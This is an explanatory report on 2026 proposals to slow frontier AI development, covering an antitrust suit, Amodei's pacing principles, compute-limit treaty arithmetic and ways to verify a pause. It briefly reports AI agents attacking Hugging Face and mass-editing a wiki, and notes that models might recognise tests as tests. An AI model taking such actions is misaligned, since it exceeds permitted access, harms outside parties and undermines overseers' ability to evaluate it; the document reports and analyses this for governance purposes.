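In September 2026, Amodei called for slower development and asked the US government to mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them. He wrote that officials would not have to take part but would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed federal safety requirements but saw no need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting work. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's policy chief confirmed the next day that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

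Amodei and Altman may have been thinking of different activities. Existing law probably allows companies to compare safety tests, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025 when each tested the other's public models. An agreement on how fast to develop new models carries much more legal risk.

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They allege that the companies agreed to improve their models more slowly, and argue that this makes subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want triple damages and an order to end the alleged agreement.

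The complaint, *Buist v. Anthropic*, relies on press reports and the executives' own statements, not leaked emails or secret witnesses. It alleges an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", with Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as the acceptance. The plaintiffs also cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. If that argument succeeds, companies will have a reason not to ask the government for permission in future.

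Stan notes that the complaint does not accuse the companies of inventing their safety concerns. The plaintiffs also accept that each company may slow down on its own and that the companies may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption. They object to the companies deciding together, without any public authority, to slow down.

The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement. Several executives can support the same idea without promising one another anything, and the companies can point to the new models they have developed since. The confirmation that they had been working together for weeks is more awkward for them, although they may have been working on tests or evaluators rather than on slowing down. Anthropic's decision to delay a model in November may be hard to judge, because Anthropic can present it as the kind of independent choice the plaintiffs accept, while the plaintiffs could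 call it the first result of a joint plan.

### Exemption or guidance

Officials and politicians from both parties have been wary of the companies' request. Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and an exemption at the same time. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that in October the Trump administration dismissed the companies' bid for a broad exemption as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out. From outside government, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

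In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of competition experts whether safety cooperation between AI companies needs special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the authorities would be useful. One suggested that the Justice Department and the FTC could give prompt opinions on specific plans, and noted that industries have often used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another cited the engineers' case and warned that if officials accepted safety as an excuse for less competition, they would soon hear many other excuses. A third wanted Congress to regulate AI directly instead. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the panel and did not publish a count of the answers, so the result doesn't show how widely other specialists agree.

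Antitrust authorities can change their guidance quickly and without Congress. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and opened an inquiry into new ones in February 2026, according to ProMarket. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room to cooperate than the argument over a waiver suggests. But the authorities often take months to give an opinion on a particular plan, and a pause may have to begin within days.

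A more serious limitation is that guidance only describes what federal officials intend to do. It does not bind private plaintiffs or the states, as Just Security points out, so the subscribers could have sued even if the FTC had approved the companies' talks. Guidance may be enough for exchanging test results, where the legal risk is modest, but it offers weak protection for an agreement to stop work.

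Existing statutes do not protect a joint pause from antitrust claims. A law that encourages joint research limits damages to the actual loss and guarantees that courts will apply the rule of reason, but Felstead (2026) notes in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that the law excludes agreements to restrict output. A 2015 law lets companies share information about cyber threats without violating antitrust law, but it does not mention pauses.

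The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which members of both parties introduced on 23 July 2026, would go further. It would protect companies that coordinate delays in developing or releasing AI to address certain dangers, including the loss of human control and help with biological or cyber weapons. The companies would have to notify the Justice Department beforehand and, if sued, prove that they had acted in good faith and only to reduce the danger. The department could still ask a court to stop them. Just Security's article supporting the bill is by people who work for an organisation that advised the sponsors.

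The bill would suit Alaga and Schuett's scheme well, because a failed test would give the companies a documented reason to act. The hardest condition to meet would be that safety is their only purpose. A pause almost always helps some company that has fallen behind, and a plaintiff would look for an email saying so. An independent auditor's decision would be better evidence of the companies' purpose than their own account. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill, so the idea has had some support in Congress despite Hawley's opposition.

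An American exemption would not protect the companies in Europe. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and both a joint commitment to pause and talks about one could break that rule. EU rules are favourable to joint research, but a pause is an agreement to do less research. Constantin writes that while Amodei can ask Washington for a waiver, "Europe has nobody to ask". Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that the EU's chief competition enforcer took the view in September that competition between AI companies reduces risk. The reasoning behind a joint pause is nearly the opposite.

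## Slower training, compute limits and a draft treaty

By mid-2026, most measures that companies and governments had adopted applied when a developer wanted to release a model. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face that summer ran on a model that OpenAI had not yet released, so withholding it from customers could not have prevented the attack. Later proposals focused more on how fast developers build models and how they use them internally.

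### After the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI disclosed the attack in July. On 18 August it announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and earns rewards for good results. According to The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety*, the company used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold while staff checked the models' behaviour in smaller runs. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) adds that much of the research on Astra, OpenAI's next model, also stopped until it could meet a tougher security standard, and that the company began rewriting its Preparedness Framework.

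These were scaling pauses, but they were short and a single company chose them for itself. They do not seem to have made OpenAI fall behind, since GPT-6 Astra shared first place on an index of general ability in October.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reports that before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents took over a German programming wiki and made more than 15,000 edits, and that OpenAI had kept quiet about it. Anthropic has reported similar breaches, and Amodei wants every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it.

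### AI that speeds up AI research

Amodei's other reason for slowing down is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then do the same. In its full form, people would no longer take part in the process.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that by May Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that the eightfold figure overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI, which the company thinks is also somewhat high.

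Claude was weaker at deciding what to do next. Anthropic picked 129 points where a researcher had taken a wrong direction and asked its models to suggest a better step. A separate copy of Claude, which was given the outcome of the work, rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's choice in 64% of cases. Where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

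The work that people still do limits how much AI can speed up a project. If AI makes four fifths of a project ten times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the project takes 28% of the original time, so it goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would go only five times as fast. Human review already limits the gain at Anthropic, where staff cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

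METR examined Anthropic more closely in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from the public version that Anthropic has crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

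The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist gives a less alarming explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason through a problem before answering. Improvement in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount in late 2025, so Anthropic may have made the same change later. If so, each company's progress sped up once, and there is less reason to expect it to speed up again. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, but thinks a shortage of compute for experiments could still hold back later gains. There is good evidence that progress sped up, but it is much less certain that it will keep accelerating.

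### Loss of control and misuse

The main fear about self-improvement is loss of control, in which developers cannot stop a model from pursuing goals they did not intend. Vetting customers protects against people who want to use a model to do harm, but not against a model that acts on its own inside its developer's network.

The two dangers still overlap. The Hugging Face attack was a cyberattack without a human attacker, and a criminal could use the same skills. Better security at a developer makes it harder for a thief to copy a model's weights and for a model to reach outside systems. Faster AI research leaves software maintainers and health authorities less time to prepare before attackers gain more capable tools. Someone who cares only about biological weapons therefore has a reason to support pacing, although DNA screening would probably do more for the same effort.

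### A request for tools

The mildest proposal of 2026 came from the companies' own staff. The 1,386 people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" that a deliberate slowdown would need, but they did not ask anyone to slow down. They argued that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the means to coordinate a slowdown.

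The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence. Anthropic endorsed the statement as a company, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and linked it to its own June research on self-improvement.

People who disagree about what should follow can still support a request this modest. In personal comments, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race", while John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Sutskever warned that a badly implemented scheme could make things worse.

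The statement does not specify who would decide to slow down, when, or by how much. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing more precisely, as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified capability level, though someone would still have to choose the level and the date.

### From Anthropic's conditions to Amodei's five principles

In June, Anthropic had gone further, saying it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same and nobody could use the pause to pull ahead in secret. There was no way to verify this yet, so the promise did not yet bind Anthropic. Anthropic argued that one laboratory could pause alone immediately, but this would mainly change which company was in front.

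In September, Amodei proposed starting before those checks were ready. First, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, and Anthropic committed to do this regardless of what its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", with government help where the law made this difficult. Lastly, in the part of the plan that deals most directly with misuse, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Nolan reports that they would begin with agreements in everyone's interest, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

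The five principles that Amodei published on 30 November would put much of this into American law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, gives the details:

- Companies would assess the risks every time they began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test all frontier models. The government could block training and internal use as well as release, under a defined procedure.
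- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
- Legislation would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

The speed limit would be a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. During that time, a company could not use a new, significantly more capable model to improve future models. It could still use the new model for other work, and its researchers could keep using older ones.

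How to slow the whole industry is more contentious. Amodei favours blocking models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, prefers to cap the compute that companies may use for AI research. Officials could measure compute more easily than judge whether safety had kept up, which depends on tests that a model might recognise as tests. But a cap would also slow useful research by companies with good safeguards.

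Mowshowitz quotes and supports two further conditions from the essay. One is that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and the other is that complying with a federal law should not protect a company from being sued for harm. The first condition is a change from the bill Anthropic circulated in October, which would have overridden some state laws.

Anthropic also adopted a small version of the plan. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving later ones. It also postponed training its next model from November to January, so its delay that autumn applied to training as well as release.

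The Democrats, who take control of Congress in January 2027, have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation they pass. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan told Stanton that Republicans have seen the consequences of inaction and may cooperate.

### Too self-interested or too weak

Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere, but argues that all the September proposals benefit Anthropic. For example, Amodei wants the government to require tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out, so its rivals would have to change more than it would. Karpf also expects Anthropic to revise the plan if it hinders the company, and thinks the Federal Trade Commission could do more to hold AI companies liable for harm. Others doubt the danger. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving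 itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology describing the big AI companies as jumping on a "hype train".

Amodei answers some of this criticism in the November essay, where he wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution", because a single defector could put the public at risk. A waiting period would also most disadvantage whichever company had the strongest new model, and that could be Anthropic. But Amodei wants to combine domestic rules with tighter controls on chip exports and on China's remote access to data centres, which would protect American companies from competition. The plan could still be sound even if it benefits him. Karpf's objection would be much weaker if officials who do not depend on the industry wrote and enforced the rules.

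Other critics think the plan would add hardly any time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes that an AI nobody can stop is six generations of Claude away. Under that assumption, six 14-day waits would add 84 days, and six 90-day waits would add about 18 months.

Häggström's calculation favors Amodei because it assumes that all progress stops during each wait. In Lifland's model, research continues with older AI systems, and the delays are much shorter. A wait of 60 to 90 days from January 2027 would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14 days would postpone the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. Putting off one large training run for six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities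 by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. These are central estimates with wide uncertainty, and they depend on assumptions about how quickly AI will automate research.

Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement. Under this plan, if China seemed determined to race anyway, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland believes making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. They therefore disagree mainly about how long safety research will take.

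### How a compute limit works

An agreement between governments needs a limit that they can measure. Training compute is a common choice because anyone who knows the size of a model and the amount of data can estimate it:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. For each token, training requires about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters. Training a model with 10¹¹ parameters (100 billion) on 10¹³ tokens (10 trillion) therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

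The formula approximates pre-training compute. If a model uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, only that fraction counts. The formula leaves out the compute used for reinforcement learning.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty that would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, but could carry out smaller runs freely.

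| Limit or model | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the draft's ban |
|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty, monitoring begins | 10²² | 0.01 |
| Draft treaty, ban begins | 10²⁴ | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 4 × 10²⁴ | 4 |
| gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model | About 5 × 10²⁴ | 5 |
| The example above | About 6 × 10²⁴ | 6 |
| EU AI Act, extra duties begin | 10²⁵ | 10 |
| California SB 53, coverage begins | 10²⁶ | 100 |

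A developer with 10¹³ tokens could legally train a model of up to about 17 billion parameters, a sixth of the size in the example. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model requires, and they consider setting it too high far worse than setting it too low.

People could keep using existing models, including those trained with more compute than the draft allows. The treaty would therefore do little about the misuse of open-weight models already released, but it would make it much harder for anyone to build stronger ones.

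### How better methods weaken the limit

A compute limit restricts capability only as long as training methods stay the same. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, the model in the example would need 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP after one year and would fall below the ban threshold after about 20 months. In just under six years, a developer could train an equally capable model without any monitoring. If methods improved tenfold a year, the model would fall below the ban threshold in about nine months and the monitoring threshold in less than three years.

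Governments could lower the limit to compensate. After a little over four years at the threefold rate, the ban would have to start at 10²² FLOP. Inspectors would have to watch ever smaller groups of chips, and eventually ordinary consumer computers could train a dangerous model.

Recent figures from OpenAI suggest that progress may now be faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses the company's data on 13 models trained since GPT-3.5. The data show how well each model predicted a fixed sample of OpenAI's code before post-training. This is measured in log-perplexity, where lower is better. The score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

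Larger training runs also improve the score, and the scores alone do not show how much of the gain came from them, so the compute needed for a given capability is not necessarily falling seven times as fast. The pseudonymous critic gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pre-training, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research all at once. If so, the fast rate may not last. But a compute limit would stop only the gains from larger runs. The accumulated research would still weaken the limit, whether people or AI had done it.

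The erosion may be slower than these calculations suggest. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) points out that many algorithmic improvements help a lot in very large training runs but hardly at all in small ones. A developer limited to 10²⁴ FLOP would gain less from them than one with no limit.

### Restricting research, and lifting the restrictions

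Because better methods can make up for less compute, Scher and colleagues would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence (AI much more capable than people at all mental work) or that would make the treaty harder to verify. Developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Monitored training runs would have to use approved methods.

A single discovery can also reduce the compute needed by as much as years of steady improvement. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of 7.2. An entirely different approach to AI might need so little compute that no limit on chips would stop it.

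The treaty, which governments could back with sanctions and stronger measures, might last for decades. Scher and colleagues leave the conditions for lifting it open to negotiation, but suggest several:

- Researchers have a record, over several years, of solving problems in making AI do what people intend.
- Experts agree that the methods would work on superintelligence.
- Strong controls exist on misuse and on the spread of dangerous models.
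- A globally monitored project carries out further development with caution.

The third condition would keep the treaty in force even after researchers had solved the problem of control, if people could still easily use AI to cause an epidemic.

AI companies hope to shorten the wait by having AI do much of the safety research. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may not be able to solve the problem, and that developers would need to trust those systems before relying on their answers. They think even a five-year pause might be too short.

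They also acknowledge serious drawbacks. People would lose the benefits of better AI, the United States would give up its lead, and a government could abuse the power to monitor researchers. They argue that the present course is more dangerous to freedom, because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. That comparison is persuasive only to someone who thinks developers could build superintelligence fairly soon, because anyone who doubts it would see the treaty as imposing decades of surveillance to prevent something that might not happen.

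Scher and colleagues admit that governments are not yet willing to sign, and propose starting with transparency and measures to build trust. They also argue that the restrictions have to begin before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe or substantially automate AI research. After that, the treaty would have to be more intrusive, because governments would need to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones. That point may be close, since Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI-assisted research.

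## Checking that a pause is being kept

A promise not to release a model is much easier to check than a promise not to use it inside the company. If a company releases a model it agreed to hold back, its rivals will know the same day, but outsiders can see almost nothing of internal use. For example, Anthropic has promised to keep each new frontier model out of its AI research for 14 days. A rival cannot tell whether an Anthropic engineer is working with the new model or the previous one, because the evidence is in Anthropic's own logs.

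A large training run falls in between. It needs thousands of chips, which somebody made, sold and installed, a great deal of electricity, and specialists who know what they are working on. Outsiders can use evidence of these to work out where a run might be taking place, but they learn much less about what the chips are doing, because a data centre also uses a lot of power when it runs models for customers. Checking a scaling pause therefore requires both physical evidence and some access to the work.

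### Evaluators inside a company

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in making any promised slowdown verifiable. The evaluators would check that a company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Access to training matters because testing a finished model cannot show whether the company kept to a waiting period while building it.

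METR had already tried a shorter version. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. That assessment covered one month. Evaluators who stay can also notice changes between assessments.

Anthropic committed in September 2026 to a continuing arrangement with independent evaluators, and its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had started. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic is also in early talks with Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked, about joining the evaluators.

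METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. But Anthropic can require METR to remove certain kinds of sensitive information, and Anthropic decides what falls into those categories. METR may disclose that it removed something and whether its conclusions depend on it. When Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from the November assessment of its research speed, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove information that could speed up other developers. That motive is reasonable here, since publishing ways to accelerate AI research would work against a slowdown.

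METR has used its freedom to disagree with the company hosting it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Financial independence, which Anthropic requires of its evaluators, may not be enough. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is still too close to the company, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks METR might have to withdraw if the legal rules for accountants applied to it.

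Anthropic could reduce the problem of social ties by adding other evaluators. Revocable access is a more serious problem, because a company that meant to break a pause could send the evaluators home first. Their departure would at least warn everyone else, if they were free to announce it.

Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, points out that inconsistent methods make evaluators' results hard to compare. This would matter a great deal in a joint pause. If one company's evaluators counted small experiments as training and another's did not, both companies could pass the check while doing quite different amounts of work.

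### How bank supervisors differ

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government examiners who work inside large banks. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking law specialist and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, thinks the two differ fundamentally in power. Bank supervisors can order a bank to stop an activity, limit its growth, force management changes and, in extreme cases, close it, while evaluators can only investigate and report. 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese account of a CNBC story, reports Hill's view that evaluators look much like an internal compliance department if the company chooses them, controls what they see and can ignore their conclusions.

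The same article quotes Albert Ziegler, whose team at the security company XBOW tests unreleased models for several developers. He agrees that evaluators have no veto, but says they can force a company to make an informed decision.

The missing veto may matter less for checking a pause than Hill suggests. A rival mainly needs to find out quickly that somebody has broken the agreement, and the penalty could come from a government or a contract. METR published its October assessment on 5 November, which would be fast enough for a year-long pause but too slow for a 14-day waiting period. A joint pause would need evaluators who could warn the other parties within days, before finishing a full report.

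Bank supervision has also had problems. Hill notes that examiners failed to prevent several major collapses, that critics often accused them afterwards of being too close to the banks, and that constant supervision costs large firms less, relative to their size, than small ones. Governments can also weaken supervision. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* describes new standards under which two American regulators limited their use of warnings and enforcement actions so that they could concentrate on material financial risks.

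Anthropic set a target of 15 December 2026 for proposing how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Public funding and a legal right of entry would address much of Gyges's criticism. But even the American law that Amodei proposes would not place evaluators in Chinese laboratories.

### Layers of checks between states

A foreign government has little reason to trust evaluators a company has invited, especially if it suspects the company's own government of helping the company cheat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers that harder case, in which a state with ample money and skill tries to avoid detection. It combines several kinds of check because each one misses something.

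| Check | What it can show | How intrusive it is | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip records | Whether chips are missing from the declared stock | Low: sales and ownership data | Can start now, but a full register takes time |
| Site inspections and cameras | How many chips a data centre holds, and whether any leave | High: foreign inspectors on site | Usable now |
| Location signals from chips | Roughly where each chip is | Low | Research |
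| Compute accounting | Chip time that no declared work explains | High: records of everything the chips do | Record-keeping is possible now; the best ways to test the records are still research |
| Power and similar measurements | Whether activity fits the declared work | Low to moderate | Research |
| Limits on connections between chips | Little by themselves, but they keep chips out of large training runs | Moderate: changes to equipment, no view of the code | Needs minor changes to existing technology |
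| Tamper-resistant processors | Whether a chip is doing its declared work | Low, if the design protects secrets | Research |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and false records | High for the people involved | Usable now |
| Intelligence gathering | Undeclared sites, purchases and hiring | High, and without consent | Usable now |

Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for hidden data centres. Only a few companies make advanced chips, whereas data centres can be hard to find and developers are learning to train one model across several sites. Inspectors would check the chips in each declared building against a register of chips, then leave cameras to show whether any were removed. The register would have to be nearly complete. If factories had shipped a million chips and inspectors could find 96%, the missing 40,000 would fill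 four data centres of 10,000 chips each.

Chips might eventually report their own location. A chip would exchange messages with servers in known places, and the delay would show the maximum distance between them. No signal travels faster than 300 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. This would spare a country many inspections and reveal only a rough position, but it requires chips that resist tampering better than existing ones.

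After inspectors find a chip, they still need to know what it is doing. Power use gives some indication, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it could reliably separate training from other work if a state tried to disguise the difference. They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast links within the group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow links would carry text to and from customers, but not the much larger flow of data that groups would have to exchange to train a model together. Inspectors would have to check the equipment but would not need to see any code.

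A more ambitious design puts a secure processor next to each AI chip. The processor could check the chip's memory against the work the owner had declared, or control which other chips the AI chip connects to. Its enclosure would destroy the chip if it detected tampering. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

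Monitoring equipment at declared sites cannot detect undeclared ones, but people who work at an undeclared site can report it. Scher and Thiergart therefore expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective for many kinds of agreement. Intelligence agencies can also look for unexplained purchases, chip rentals and hiring. But their evidence is often awkward to use, because publishing it may reveal how it was obtained.

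Several imperfect checks can together make a violation likely to be detected. If three independent checks each have a 50% chance of exposing a violation, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87.5%. In the earlier example of two developers deciding whether to race, a detection rate of 75% meant that each needed to be two thirds sure the other would pause before pausing was the better choice. At 87.5%, each would need to be only 57% sure. Real checks are not fully independent, though, and two may fail for the same reason. For example, inspectors who rely on an inaccurate chip register will visit the wrong buildings.

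### Accounting for the chips' time

Compute accounting works like a financial audit. The owner of a data centre records what its chips did, and inspectors check the records and look for any chip time left unexplained.

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Together they perform:

10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

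The owner declares one training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Inspectors can check that figure against the size of the model and the amount of training data. The run accounts for about a third of the total, so the inspectors must ask what the chips did with the other 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The remaining compute may have been used to serve customers. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so that compute would cover roughly 100 trillion tokens, or a little over a trillion a day. Inspectors could compare that figure with the company's bills and network traffic. The match would be rough, because chips often calculate less efficiently when serving customers than when training a model, so fewer tokens could take up the same amount of time.

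A company with many customers and a company with a second, undeclared training run could have the same total, so inspectors also need to test individual records. One method is to repeat a random sample of the declared work and check whether the results match. If one record in every hundred were false, and repeating the work always exposed a false record, a sample of 300 would expose at least one about 95% of the time. But the work may involve secret code and data, so both sides would need a data centre that they trusted not to leak them, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

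A lower limit on training makes the accounting harder. With a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, inspectors could rule out a violation in this data centre by explaining just over two thirds of its work. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which these chips could complete in about three days. Inspectors would then have to explain about 97% of the work, and a visit every three months could not replace continuous monitoring. They would also have to add up the unexplained work at different sites. If 3% of the work at each of ten such data centres were unexplained, the total would be over 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than nine times the limit.

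Accounting is even less useful for checking how a company uses its models, because a chip does much the same calculations whether it is generating text for a customer or code for the company's own researchers. Inspectors could therefore mistake a breach of a waiting period for normal service unless they could see who was using the model and for what. Scher and Thiergart suggest tight security to keep a model's weights inside a particular data centre, so that inspectors could watch all the copies in one place.

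### Why research is harder to check

The draft treaty would also restrict research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could check compliance with such restrictions, but does not specify which research to ban.

The main difficulty is that many experiments are small. Scher cites Barnett's analysis of the new methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed around half of these methods with less computing capacity than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide, or around 10²¹ FLOP in total. That is a tenth of the level at which monitoring would begin under the draft treaty. The data centre in the accounting example could do that much computation in about four minutes, and no audit of 90 days' work could account for computing time that precisely. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips in the world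 with the capacity of eight H100s.

Three things make the task less difficult. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who want to advance the frontier eventually need more chips, and larger numbers of chips are easier to detect. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Most people and companies also obey the law. Scher guesses that a ban would reduce frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative.

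Even the upper end of that range would make a large difference. In the earlier example, better methods brought a model below the treaty's ban in about 20 months. If a 90% cut in effort slowed progress by the same proportion, the same improvement would take about 16 years. Progress may slow by less than that, because a small group can make an important discovery and AI may do more of the research.

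If AI systems could do the work of human researchers, the small number of human experts would no longer limit what a hidden project could do, because software is much easier to copy and conceal than people are. But governments could watch AI systems closely without raising the same objections about privacy and rights. Scher and Thiergart also suggest designing models to refuse to help anyone break an international agreement. They thought this was probably feasible for the models of 2024 after a few years of work, but perhaps extremely difficult for more capable ones.

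Scher lists 28 measures, some of which prevent banned research instead of detecting it. Organisations already working near the frontier would declare themselves and accept the closest supervision. Inspectors could work there full-time, as US Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Each organisation could register its research plans in advance, and at least five employees from different divisions could regularly sign statements that no banned work was under way. Inspectors could also test its models for improvements that its declared research did not explain, which is roughly equivalent to looking for unexplained chip time.

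These measures suit well-known companies that generally follow the law, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, but do little against a secret government project. Scher would rely mainly on whistleblowers, intelligence, interviews and searches to find one. The American financial regulator's whistleblower programme offers informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could also offer asylum to informants and their families. An international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches. This would prevent governments from protecting their own projects or using inspections to harass rivals.

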